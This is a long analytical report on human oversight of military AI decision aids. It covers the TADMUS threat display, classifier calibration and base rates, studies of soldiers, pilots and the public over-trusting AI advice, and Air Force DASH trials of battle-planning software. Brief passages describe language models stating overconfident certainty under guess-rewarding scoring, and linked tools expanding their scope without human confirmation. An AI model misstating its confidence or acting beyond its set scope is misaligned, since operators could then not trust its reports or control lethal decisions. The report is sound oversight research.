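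The statistical evidence is modest. For the drop in spoken sensor data, the test statistic was 2.16, just above the usual significance threshold of 2.13. The test appears to treat 16 pairs of runs as independent even though they came from only eight teams, which would make the result look stronger than it is. Morrison and colleagues credit the display with lowering workload, but they report no measurement of it. They also could not tell which parts of the display produced the gains, because they tested all of them together.

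The largest gap is that Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams fired at friendly or civilian aircraft with and without the display, although this kind of error prompted the research. Officers thought the display would help prevent such mistakes, but that is an opinion. The measured gain was in timely defence, which is closer to what the crew of the USS Stark needed.

Eight teams could hardly have settled the question anyway. The first experiment recorded two improper engagements in 24 runs, which the researchers counted as errors because the officers had skipped required steps, not necessarily because they had chosen the wrong targets. At that rate, the 16 runs without the display would have produced one or two. Even if the runs with the display had produced none, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

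### From the laboratory to ships

In 1999 Johnston and colleagues described plans for a larger final experiment. It would compare eight teams of six people using normal displays with eight teams given both the new display and special training. Team members would rate their workload after each scenario, and an eye tracker would estimate mental effort from pupil size. Because the second group received both the display and the training, better results from that group would not show how much the display contributed. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to refine the procedure.

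The display was still a prototype 11 years after the shootdown. It ran in step with the simulator but exchanged no data with it, and role-players handled any discrepancies. The programme's papers from the 1990s therefore contain no evidence of how the display performed at sea. The training was closer to practical use. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced computer course that grew out of the programme as the Navy put more emphasis on training aboard ship. A separate project adapted the programme's team-debriefing method for shipboard instructors.

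In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher used further studies of how Navy officers judge aircraft to propose guidelines for a threat-assessment display.

### What testing under stress can reveal

A test in a quiet room would probably have found nothing wrong with the Vincennes's altitude readout. The readout was accurate, and the reports that reached Rogers were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. The weakness appeared when people had to remember earlier numbers while following other events and listening to a crowded voice circuit. The TADMUS scenarios recreated these conditions, and experienced officers made similar mistakes. This is a strong reason to test displays under a full workload with several competing tasks.

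The experiments cannot show how much of the officers' trouble came from stress, because the researchers did not also run an easy version of the same scenarios. The display might have helped just as much without stress. The simulator also did not reproduce fear, prolonged fatigue or the knowledge that a mistake could kill people. And the officers knew that something would happen within half an hour, whereas the Patriot crews in Iraq had to stay alert through long periods when nothing happened.

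The tests were also limited because the prototype took clean data straight from the simulator. They did not show what would happen if a false transponder code appeared in the list of evidence. The prototype also used fixed rules that counted each reading for or against a threat, and designers could easily turn those rules into a list of reasons. A machine-learning system that labels a vehicle as a tank may produce only the label and a score. Its designers could still add a track history like the prototype's, showing when each sensor saw the vehicle and how the label had changed since, but they would need another method to produce reliable evidence for and against the label.

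## Experiments on showing people how sure the system is

The TADMUS prototype presented its evidence in words, but the simplest uncertainty display for a machine-learning classifier shows the software's score as a percentage beside the label. Researchers have tested such displays on soldiers, pilots and other volunteers, and some of the displays helped. But people can misread even an accurate percentage, as a short calculation shows.

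### What a "hostile" label is worth

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on both hostile and harmless objects, and 5% of the objects in an area are hostile. If it labels 1,000 objects, the average result is:

| | Labelled "hostile" | Labelled "harmless" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless objects | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | **140** | **860** | **1,000** |

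Of the 140 objects labelled "hostile", only 45 are hostile, so the label is right 32% of the time. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

A "harmless" label is right 99.4% of the time. As in the Patriot example, there are so many harmless objects that false alarms outnumber real threats.

A notice reading "accuracy: 90%" would be true, since 900 of the 1,000 labels are correct. But an officer looking at a "hostile" label needs to know how often "hostile" labels are correct, and would overestimate that rate almost threefold by relying on the 90% figure.

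The same software's "hostile" label is also more reliable in places where more of the objects are hostile. If half of the objects were hostile, as they might be on a test range, the label would be right 90% of the time. If 20% were hostile, it would be right 69% of the time, and if 1% were, only 8%. To make the label 90% reliable where 5% of objects are hostile, engineers would have to raise the classifier's accuracy on harmless objects from 90% to about 99.5%.

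A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose another classifier, equally accurate but using a different sensor, examines the 140 objects labelled "hostile". It would confirm about 40 of the 45 real threats and about 10 of the 95 false ones, so an object that both classifiers label hostile would be a real threat 81% of the time. But the pair would miss about 10 of the original 50 threats, while the first classifier alone missed five.

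Errors also accumulate when software makes many judgments about one thing. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives the example of an inspection system that is right on 95% of images and needs up to 30 images to cover a large item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on an item that needs 30 images is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

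### Where the score comes from

An image classifier typically calculates a raw score for each possible label and then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two labels, "tank" and "bus", the usual formula for the tank's share is

e^(tank score) / (e^(tank score) + e^(bus score))

Raw scores of 2 for "tank" and 0 for "bus" give 88% for "tank". Scores of 4 and 0 give 98%. The software picks the same label both times, so its accuracy is the same, but the second version shows much higher confidence.

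Training can push the raw scores for different labels too far apart. It keeps rewarding the model for giving the correct label a higher probability, even after the model gets the example right. A large network can learn to give nearly 100% to almost every training image and then be just as confident about new images, on which it makes more mistakes. Engineers can often correct this by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, chosen so that the percentages match the model's accuracy on images held back from training. With two labels whose scores differ by 4, for instance, dividing by 2 lowers the probability of the higher-scoring label from 98% to 88%.

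That correction holds only while the mix of objects stays the same. If engineers calibrated the classifier in the opening example on a test set that was half hostile, they would correctly attach 90% to a "hostile" label. In an area where 5% of objects were hostile, the correct figure would be 32%. The software could recalculate the figure only if someone supplied the true proportion of hostile objects, which is rarely known in war.

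Unfamiliar objects cause a harder problem. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate it with a curve fitted through 11 points that lie roughly on a parabola. The curve follows the parabola well where the points are close together. In a wide gap between two points, there is no data to constrain the curve, so it can stray far from the truth, yet it still gives a value at every position. Similarly, a classifier trained on tanks and buses will label a combine harvester as one or the other, perhaps with 95% confidence.

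Several methods can detect some of these cases. Engineers can train several models separately and compare their outputs, which tend to match on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. Stadelmann and colleagues caution that such methods often need a lot of computing power and expertise, that many commercial systems don't include them, and that a model can still give a wrong answer with high confidence. For example, models trained on the same mislabelled photographs could all make the same error.

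A single percentage also hides the reason for doubt. In *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, Couch and Miller (2025) propose a cockpit display that separates belief, disbelief and ignorance. If the three shares must add up to 100%, strong but conflicting evidence might give 45% belief that an aircraft is an enemy, 45% disbelief and 10% ignorance. Almost no evidence might give 5%, 5% and 90%. An ordinary display could show "50%" in both cases, but the pilot should respond differently to each. In the first case, the pilot can ask which sensor disagrees and why. In the second, the pilot needs to take another look at the aircraft. Couch and Miller, who work at the US Air Force's graduate school, present the design without a trial.

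### When a language model states its confidence

Large language models complicate this because they can generate fluent statements about their own certainty. The model calculates probabilities for the next word, which are not probabilities that a statement is true, since the same fact can be worded in many ways. If a staff officer asks how sure the model is and the answer is "85%", the model has generated that number in the same way as the rest of its text. The number may be informative, but establishing that requires counting how many of the answers given "85%" turn out to be right.

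A fluent explanation is poor evidence that an answer is right. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that was asked about a surgeon who refuses to operate on a boy because the boy is his son. The question stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, but the model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother and added an explanation about people's assumption that surgeons are male. "Mother" is the answer to a well-known riddle with nearly the same wording, which had presumably appeared many times in the model's training data.

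Asking a model the same question ten times and counting the matching answers gives another measure of its confidence. This can expose guessing, because the model's guesses will vary. It would not expose an error like the surgeon's, which the model might repeat every time.

The way developers score answers affects how often a model says it is unsure. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that is 30% sure will score higher on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses four points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 80% sure. A military buyer could ask which scoring a supplier used and test the model's stated confidence on the buyer's own questions.

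### Numbers, words, colours, pictures and sets

Even a well-calibrated figure has to reach a busy person in a usable form. The examples below are invented.

| Format | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "Hostile: 32%" | Precise, and easy to check against results | Needs reading and some skill with percentages |
| Word | "Possibly hostile" | Quick to read or say over a radio | People disagree about what "possibly" means |
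| Colour or blur | A faded symbol | Visible at a glance | Hard to read exactly, and fading can hide the object |
| Graphic | Three of ten dots filled | Shows a frequency that people can count | Takes up space and adds clutter |
| Set of answers | "Tank or truck" | Names the alternatives to rule out | A long list is of little use |

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) summarises earlier research on some of these formats. People rated fuzziness and location as more intuitive signs of uncertainty than size or transparency. Frequencies such as "1 out of 10" communicated risk better than percentages, especially to people who were less comfortable with numbers. Even experts frequently misread error bars, the lines on a graph that show a range. Most of this research concerned information such as weather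 maps and medical risks, which people can study at leisure.

A set of answers can come with a guarantee of how often it contains the right one. Engineers run the classifier on images it was not trained on and find the cutoff score that the correct label reaches in 90% of cases. The display then shows every label that reaches the cutoff. If the cutoff is 15%, and a new image scores 55% for "tank", 30% for "truck" and 10% for "bus", the display shows "tank or truck". These sets will contain the right answer about 90% of the time, provided the new images resemble those used to choose the cutoff.

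Base rates can undermine this guarantee too. If 5% of objects are hostile, the software could leave "hostile" out of every hostile object's set and still be right for the other 95% of objects. Engineers can prevent this by choosing a separate cutoff for each kind of object, though that requires enough examples of the rare kinds.

### Rifle sights that identify friends

Some of the most relevant military experiments concern aids that help infantry avoid shooting their own side. Like identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment on aircraft, a device on the rifle queries transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets. If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown".

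The chance that an "unknown" is an enemy depends on the mix of friends and enemies nearby. If 95% of transponders work and a patrol meets 80 friendly soldiers and 20 enemies, the aid will report "unknown" for all 20 enemies and four friends, so 83% of the "unknowns" are enemies. If the patrol meets 95 friends and five enemies, only about half of the "unknowns" are enemies, even though the device is just as reliable.

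The Canadian researchers Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether people adjust to such differences. In a simulation, 24 participants decided whether to shoot, sometimes alone and sometimes with an aid whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of them how reliable the aid was. They measured response bias, the willingness to treat a target as hostile, separately from the ability to tell friend from foe. Someone using the aid well should be more willing to shoot when the aid's "unknown" reports are more reliable.

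Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience. Trust in the aid correlated with reliance on it, but belief about its reliability did not, so knowing the right figure did not guarantee that people would act on it.

Telling people a reliability figure before a mission is of limited use if reliability changes during it. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson therefore put the information on the display. They compared a pie chart with a random mesh, and tested each with target identity and reliability either combined in one symbol or shown separately. People relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both. They also told targets apart better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment, which used brief views of still scenes, the mesh had this advantage only when the aid was less reliable.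 The combined symbol probably helped because people could not read the identity without also seeing how reliable it was.

A live-fire test came closer to real conditions than these simulations did. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 US military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was right either 100% or 60% of the time, while goggles dimmed their view to different degrees. Neither the dimming nor the aid's reliability significantly changed how many enemy targets they missed, and using the aid did not noticeably slow them down. With 12 people, the test may have been too small to detect even quite large effects. It also did not vary how the aid displayed its reliability.

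### Soldiers with a threat estimate in view

Gardony and colleagues tested two newer displays on active-duty US soldiers in virtual reality. A figure walked towards the soldier down an urban street, starting 75 or 50 metres away, and the soldier had to decide from its camouflage whether it was friendly or hostile. The researchers blended two camouflage patterns to make some figures ambiguous. The soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian, and an on-screen score encouraged them to be quick.

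In one condition, the software only drew a box around the figure. In the other two, it added an estimate of the threat, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The estimate, which did not come from a real AI, changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer. The analysis included 29 of the 36 soldiers who took part.

The researchers found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, though they had expected the estimates to reduce errors and the dots to work best. Distance mattered more, with errors on 40% of figures that started far away and 30% of those that started nearer.

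The displays may have changed the kind of error, though. With only the box, the soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy". When a distant figure wore unmixed camouflage, about 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" answers. The error rate for "enemy" answers was 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar, while the rate for "friendly" answers hardly changed. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the soldiers trusted the estimate more when the target was hard to see.

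The result is also worrying, because a wrong "enemy" answer means shooting at a friend. But the evidence is weak. The range of plausible values for the box (6% to 34%) overlaps with the range for the dots (20% to 47%), and the range published for the bar is probably a misprint, because it does not include the bar's own estimate.

Timing is one possible explanation. Soldiers answered in 3.3 seconds on average, before a distant figure had come much closer, so they saw the estimate when it was least accurate. In an earlier version of the task without the score, answers took 15.7 seconds on average. If timing is the reason, a display that improves with time must show users that waiting would help, and they must be in a situation where they can safely wait.

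### Labels on a tactical map

People at headquarters usually see uncertain identifications on a map. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compares two ways of displaying the uncertainty of AI target recognition in the Tactical Awareness Kit, a military map application. One design printed the probabilities in a label beside each target. The other showed a dot and revealed the details when the user moved the pointer over it.

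The label gave users the best awareness of the situation. It also ensured that they saw all the probabilities, which users of the dots had to look for. This matches the Canadian finding that identity and reliability should appear together. But dots keep a crowded map readable, and a map with 200 labels might be much harder to use than the one in the experiment.

The experiment had few users, and the simulation paused at decision points while the researchers tested what the users knew. Pauses make awareness easier to measure, but they remove the time pressure that would discourage someone from hovering over a dot. A fairer test of the two designs would run the battle without pauses and count how many doubtful identifications each user checked.

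Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) argue in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* that explanations people study away from the task are poorly suited to urgent physical work. For headsets, they propose measuring trust and displaying it to the wearer. The lead author works for the US Army. The paper is a perspective, not a trial.

### Confidence that changes during a flight

The best evidence that a confidence display improves decisions comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis may cause a stall.

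Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. The researchers told 15 of them how reliable the aid was overall, while the other 15 saw its confidence change as they flew. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The changing figure gave these pilots a reason to treat one piece of advice differently from the next, which an overall percentage cannot do. An aid that is right 80% of the time might be almost always right in some conditions and little better than chance in others. If it always shows "80%", the pilot cannot tell which is which. The benefit depends on the figure tracking the aid's real accuracy, and a badly calibrated figure could lead pilots to rely on the aid in the wrong cases.

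The form of an aid's advice matters as well as its displayed confidence. In another icing experiment, Sarter and colleagues compared displays describing the problem with displays giving the pilot commands. Accurate information of either kind improved performance. Inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than they did without any aid, and the harm was greatest with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. They concluded that descriptions may be preferable in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A target-recommendation program that displays "strike" is giving a command, while one that displays "large tracked vehicle, seen by one sensor" is closer to giving a description.

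### How often people follow wrong advice

The benefit of a confidence display depends partly on how often people follow bad advice without one. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

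Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time. If hardly anyone switched after the adviser agreed, participants therefore switched after nearly half of the disagreements.

People with a moderate background in AI switched their answers on its advice most often, 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about a technology and that more knowledge teaches them its limits. Some of the switches were correct, so these rates don't measure how often each group made mistakes.

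The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. After allowing for other factors, people changed their minds on the AI's advice only about 1.7 percentage points more often when it was described as extensively tested. The description had the least effect on people who distrusted AI in general. This suggests that a general assurance about a system has little effect on people who have already made up their minds about AI.

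In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

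The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44% of trials compared with 45%, so whatever protected them from bad advice did not help them accept good advice. Someone who ignores a correct warning that a vehicle is a bus may do as much harm as someone who accepts a false label.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The adjusted figures account for this, but the adjustment may not remove the whole difference. The two surveys also took place in different years, 2022 and 2025, and public experience with AI grew a great deal in between.

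Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time for an adviser described as well tested and 4.6% of the time for one described as still in testing, whereas the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible given what the cadets had read, but the described testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment could not show that paying attention to such descriptions improves decisions.

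### Reversing a decision to kill

People deferred much more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but its advice was actually random.

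| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

A life-size robot in the room influenced people no more than one on a screen. In the online experiment, even a plain machine that showed its assessment in a text box changed people's identifications 65% of the time. Participants who changed their answers had been less confident at first than those who kept them, averaging 49% against 66% in the laboratory.

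Participants in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and nobody told them how well they or the robot were doing. Given that belief, switching to the robot's answer when they disagreed was reasonable. If a person and an independent adviser are both right 72% of the time, each is equally likely to be right in a disagreement, so a better adviser is more likely to be right than the person. The participants' belief was mistaken, because the robot was right only 50% of the time. A display of its true accuracy might have corrected the belief, but Holbrook and colleagues did not test one.

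They suggest other remedies, such as making people think for a set time before they see the advice, or giving advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in a study about planning healthy meals. However, participants in the drone mission and the aircraft survey had already committed to an answer before they saw any advice. Many military displays show the machine's label with the object or before it. People may rely on advice even more when they have no answer of their own to defend.

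Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the drone task did not resemble real target identification, and their participants were students and people recruited online. Trained staff can also be swayed, at least on matters of judgment. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed civilians, 30 cadets moved towards it. The robot and the human were equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

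No control group of cadets answered twice without advice, so some might have changed their minds anyway. The result still suggests that advice can sway moral judgments, and no display could show a calibrated percentage for those.

### Which displays helped, and what nobody has tested

Only the changing confidence figure in McGuirl and Sarter's simulator clearly reduced a dangerous outcome. The Canadian experiments support telling users how reliable an aid is and putting that information in the same symbol as the identification, since both made people's reliance more appropriate. The evidence on the map labels is about awareness, and better awareness does not always lead to better decisions. The soldiers' bar and dots seem to have increased trust without improving accuracy, and more trust helps only if people had trusted the system too little. Trust is also the outcome named in the title of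 *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), which concerns the control of drones that fly alongside fighter aircraft.

None of these experiments combined trained military staff, realistic stress and a modern AI model. The soldiers in virtual reality worked under time pressure and had a second task, but the estimate they saw was simulated. The icing aid used a neural network from 20 years ago, and the pilots were not in combat. The large surveys showed people a sentence on a screen instead of a working AI. Fatigue has received little attention, although in a test with 22 drone operators it appeared to change the effects of their trust in a target-identification aid.

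A convincing trial would have to be large because the errors that matter are rare. If a new display halved the share of false "hostile" labels that operators accept, from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 false labels for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The classifier described at the start of this section produces 95 false labels per 1,000 objects, so operators would have to judge about 4,500 objects with each display. At ten seconds per object, that is more than 12 hours of continuous work for each display, shared among the participants.

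Researchers usually save time by making the machine wrong much more often, up to half of the time in the aircraft survey and the drone mission. This changes what they are measuring. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators who have seen a system give 500 correct answers in a row may pay little attention to its confidence figure on the 501st. A one-hour experiment in which the system is often wrong cannot show whether they would.

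## US Air Force trials of AI that proposes battle plans

Most of the experiments on confidence displays asked people to judge a single label. A plan is harder to judge because it combines many choices, and one bad choice can ruin it. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested software that proposes courses of action to air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control station. The trials, held in Las Vegas, are called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The software produced plans far faster than people did, but the Air Force has acknowledged that some of those plans would not have worked.

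### The tasks and the scores

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the three sprints in 2025 covered one. After the first sprint, its leader said that machine support could reduce decision time and improve decisions (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

The second sprint covered "match effectors", the task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to build tools for it. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes 45-minute simulations in which battle managers tried the tools and told the programmers what to change. When an order came in, a tool produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. One attack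 might need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. At the end, the Air Force compared crews with and without the software on speed, number of options and quality, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

In May 2026 a larger trial, MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), joined the three tasks together.

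| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible against a target | Planning seven times faster with software | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the weapons | People: three plans in about 16 minutes. Software: ten in about 8 seconds | Error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draw up the whole course of action | People: about 19 minutes. Software: under a minute | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
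| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One team: one task in 50 to 60 minutes alone, five or six with software | No figure given |

Air Force officers have given different figures for how much time the software saves. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports the times for DASH 2 that Major General Robert Claude gave to reporters, which make the software 120 times faster, or 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain at sixteenfold. His figure may be lower because it includes time that people spent working with the software. If so, it is more useful, because a crew also needs time to read and check what the software produces.

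Ohlund said that the software's error rate was comparable to people's, while Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both can be true, since people's plans also contained errors. Ohlund added that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid and estimated that a single fix would have raised the share above 90%, but the Air Force did not report a second test.

The 97% score in DASH 3 should be treated with more caution. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports it for the best of the tools from seven teams and gives no score for the others. Ohlund explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately gave crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and one hour to solve them. One participant had two years' training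 and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, and people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company with the best score had converted all of it into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to keep converting new information as the facts changed.

The low human score is still informative, because crews would also face unfamiliar problems in a real war involving several services, and few of the studies described so far put military staff under comparable pressure.

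*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) lists several planning products on the market, including one that Thales advertises as giving commanders "actionable insights when they need it most". The Air Force kept the companies in DASH 2 anonymous, so buyers cannot use the scores to check such advertising.

The evidence from 2026 is thinner. The MASH figure in the table is one captain's estimate, quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. The captain compared the team's speed with the software to its speed without it a week earlier, so practice may account for part of the gain. Two months later, Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was continuing and that initial trends showed much faster decisions. In September the Air Force described another sprint, in which the rules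 of engagement changed while crews were working. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no accuracy figures for it.

Accuracy matters more when tools work in sequence. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. A later tool might correct an earlier mistake, but it might also base a detailed plan on the wrong weapon.

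### Editing a plan with a hidden flaw

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives an example of a bad plan. The software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. The plan would look normal because the weapon exists and the aircraft can carry it.

This flaw is an omission, whereas a hallucination is an output with invented or irrelevant content. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3, but that does not rule out omissions like this one. The 97% score doesn't rule them out either, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

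To catch the flaw, a battle manager has to know how the weapon's sensor works and what the weather is over the target. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he did not have the training to make full use of other services' systems. He valued the software because it suggested options he would not have considered, such as a satellite in place of a reconnaissance aircraft, but those options would also be the hardest for him to check.

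Some tools displayed reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. But if a tool doesn't take weather into account, the reasons it displays won't include weather. A list of what the software left out, such as "cloud cover: not checked", would be more useful. Designers could produce this list by comparing the software's inputs with a standard planning checklist, without estimating any probabilities.

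Even when an officer spots the flaw, correcting it may create another. Suppose a plan sends a fighter 15 minutes away to attack a radar with an infrared-guided missile, while a jamming aircraft protects the area from minute 10 to minute 25. The officer replaces the missile with a satellite-guided bomb because the bomb works through cloud. The only aircraft carrying that bomb is 30 minutes away, so it would arrive five minutes after the protection ended. Letting officers edit a plan is therefore a poor override unless the software rechecks the whole plan after each change and shows any new problems.

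Rejecting the plan outright avoids this problem, but replacing it takes time. A crew that takes 16 minutes to write three plans by hand needs about five minutes per plan, so it cannot write a replacement if the attack must begin in three minutes. It can then either choose another of the software's plans, which may have the same flaw, or not attack.

The person who edits a battle plan may not be the one who approves it. Ohlund notes that an air battle manager has no authority to order an action in space or cyberspace and instead prepares options for a general. The general can reject all of them but may not know which alternatives the software or the battle manager discarded.

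### What the enemy will do

Probasco and colleagues distinguish predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate whether an aircraft has enough fuel, and engineers can check the answer. Some uncertainty about what the enemy will do will remain however good the model is. Some governments hope AI can remove that uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement that foresees AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment".

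A single success rate would hide the difference between the two kinds of prediction. Suppose that an enemy radar may stay where it is or move before the attack, and that the software offers two plans with these invented chances of success:

| | Radar stays | Radar moves |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: strike the known position | 90% | 20% |
| Plan B: search, then strike | 65% | 60% |

If the radar is equally likely to stay or move, Plan A works 55% of the time and Plan B 62.5%. Plan A is better only if the radar has more than about a 62% chance of staying. A display could show the table and this threshold, so the commander would know to judge whether the chance of staying is above it. A display that showed only "Plan B: 62.5%" would leave out the assumption that staying and moving were equally likely.

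The enemy may also work out which plan to expect. If a radar crew anticipated Plan A, it would move, and the plan's chances would fall to 20%. Game theory deals with choices in which each side's best action depends on the other's. Ohlund said the sprint reported in September 2026 had focused on game theory.

Calibration would be very difficult here. Engineers can compare a classifier's labels with thousands of photographs, but they have few wars to learn from, and each enemy behaves differently. Probasco and colleagues note that few models of combat that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated. According to an earlier report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown institute that published Probasco's study, commanders turn to AI to reduce uncertainty but then face a new uncertainty about whether the AI will fail.

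### Which questions the software may answer

Planning software can have limits on time and area, as a weapon can, but it also needs a limit on which questions it may answer. The tools in DASH 2 had a narrow task, which was to rank weapons for a target that someone else had chosen. Donovan, by contrast, is a chatbot that Scale AI markets for use with classified government data. A user could ask a chatbot how far an aircraft can fly and then whether the enemy will surrender, and both answers might sound equally certain. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses or guardrails can confuse operators and lead to misuse.

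A designer could enforce the limit by making the software accept only certain kinds of request. It might calculate routes and list what an enemy unit can do, but refuse to forecast what the unit will do. That would block some useful analysis, and staff could avoid the restriction by asking how a "typical" unit behaves. A milder rule would allow forecasts but label them as judgments and exclude them from the plan's score.

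Linking tools together can expand what the software does without anyone deciding that it should. Weapon matching starts with a target that people have identified, but in MASH, according to Ohlund, the first tool identified and categorised potential "entities" for the next tools to act on. A crew might then review a finished plan without separately checking its targets. To prevent this, the program that links the tools could wait for a person to confirm each identification before passing it on.

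CSET's framework for commanders covers scope, data and human-machine interaction. Weapon matching is a fairly easy case for it, because much of the task is physics, but it still raises these questions:

| Part of the framework | Concern | Question for weapon matching |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Conditions differ from those the developers used | Does a tool built around one simulated battle still work with new weapons or another enemy? |
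| Scope | Some predictions concern people | Does the ranking assume that the target will stay put? |
| Data | Poor quality | Are the fuel, weather and weapon figures current? |
| Data | Skewed or scarce | Do the success rates come from tests without enemy jamming? |
| Human-machine interaction | Users' biases | Does the crew check the top option as carefully as one of its own? |
| Human-machine interaction | Organisational biases | Has the headquarters cut staff or deadlines because the tool is fast? |

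The framework does not set a pass mark for any of these questions. CSET is more concrete, recommending that commanders decide when, where and in what context staff may use a system. It also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination, that units renew their certification regularly, and that an officer in each unit record the system's flaws and users' mistakes. A crew might qualify to use the weapon-matching tool against ships in one region but need a new certificate for another. Directive 3000.09 requires none of this for purely advisory software, the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise.

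NATO's research organisation has also studied this problem, using the term "meaningful human control". According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, its research group sees control as depending on people and technology together, rather than as a simple attribute of a system, and as needing attention at different phases of the system's life. The group identifies 17 possible methods, from design guidelines to metrics.

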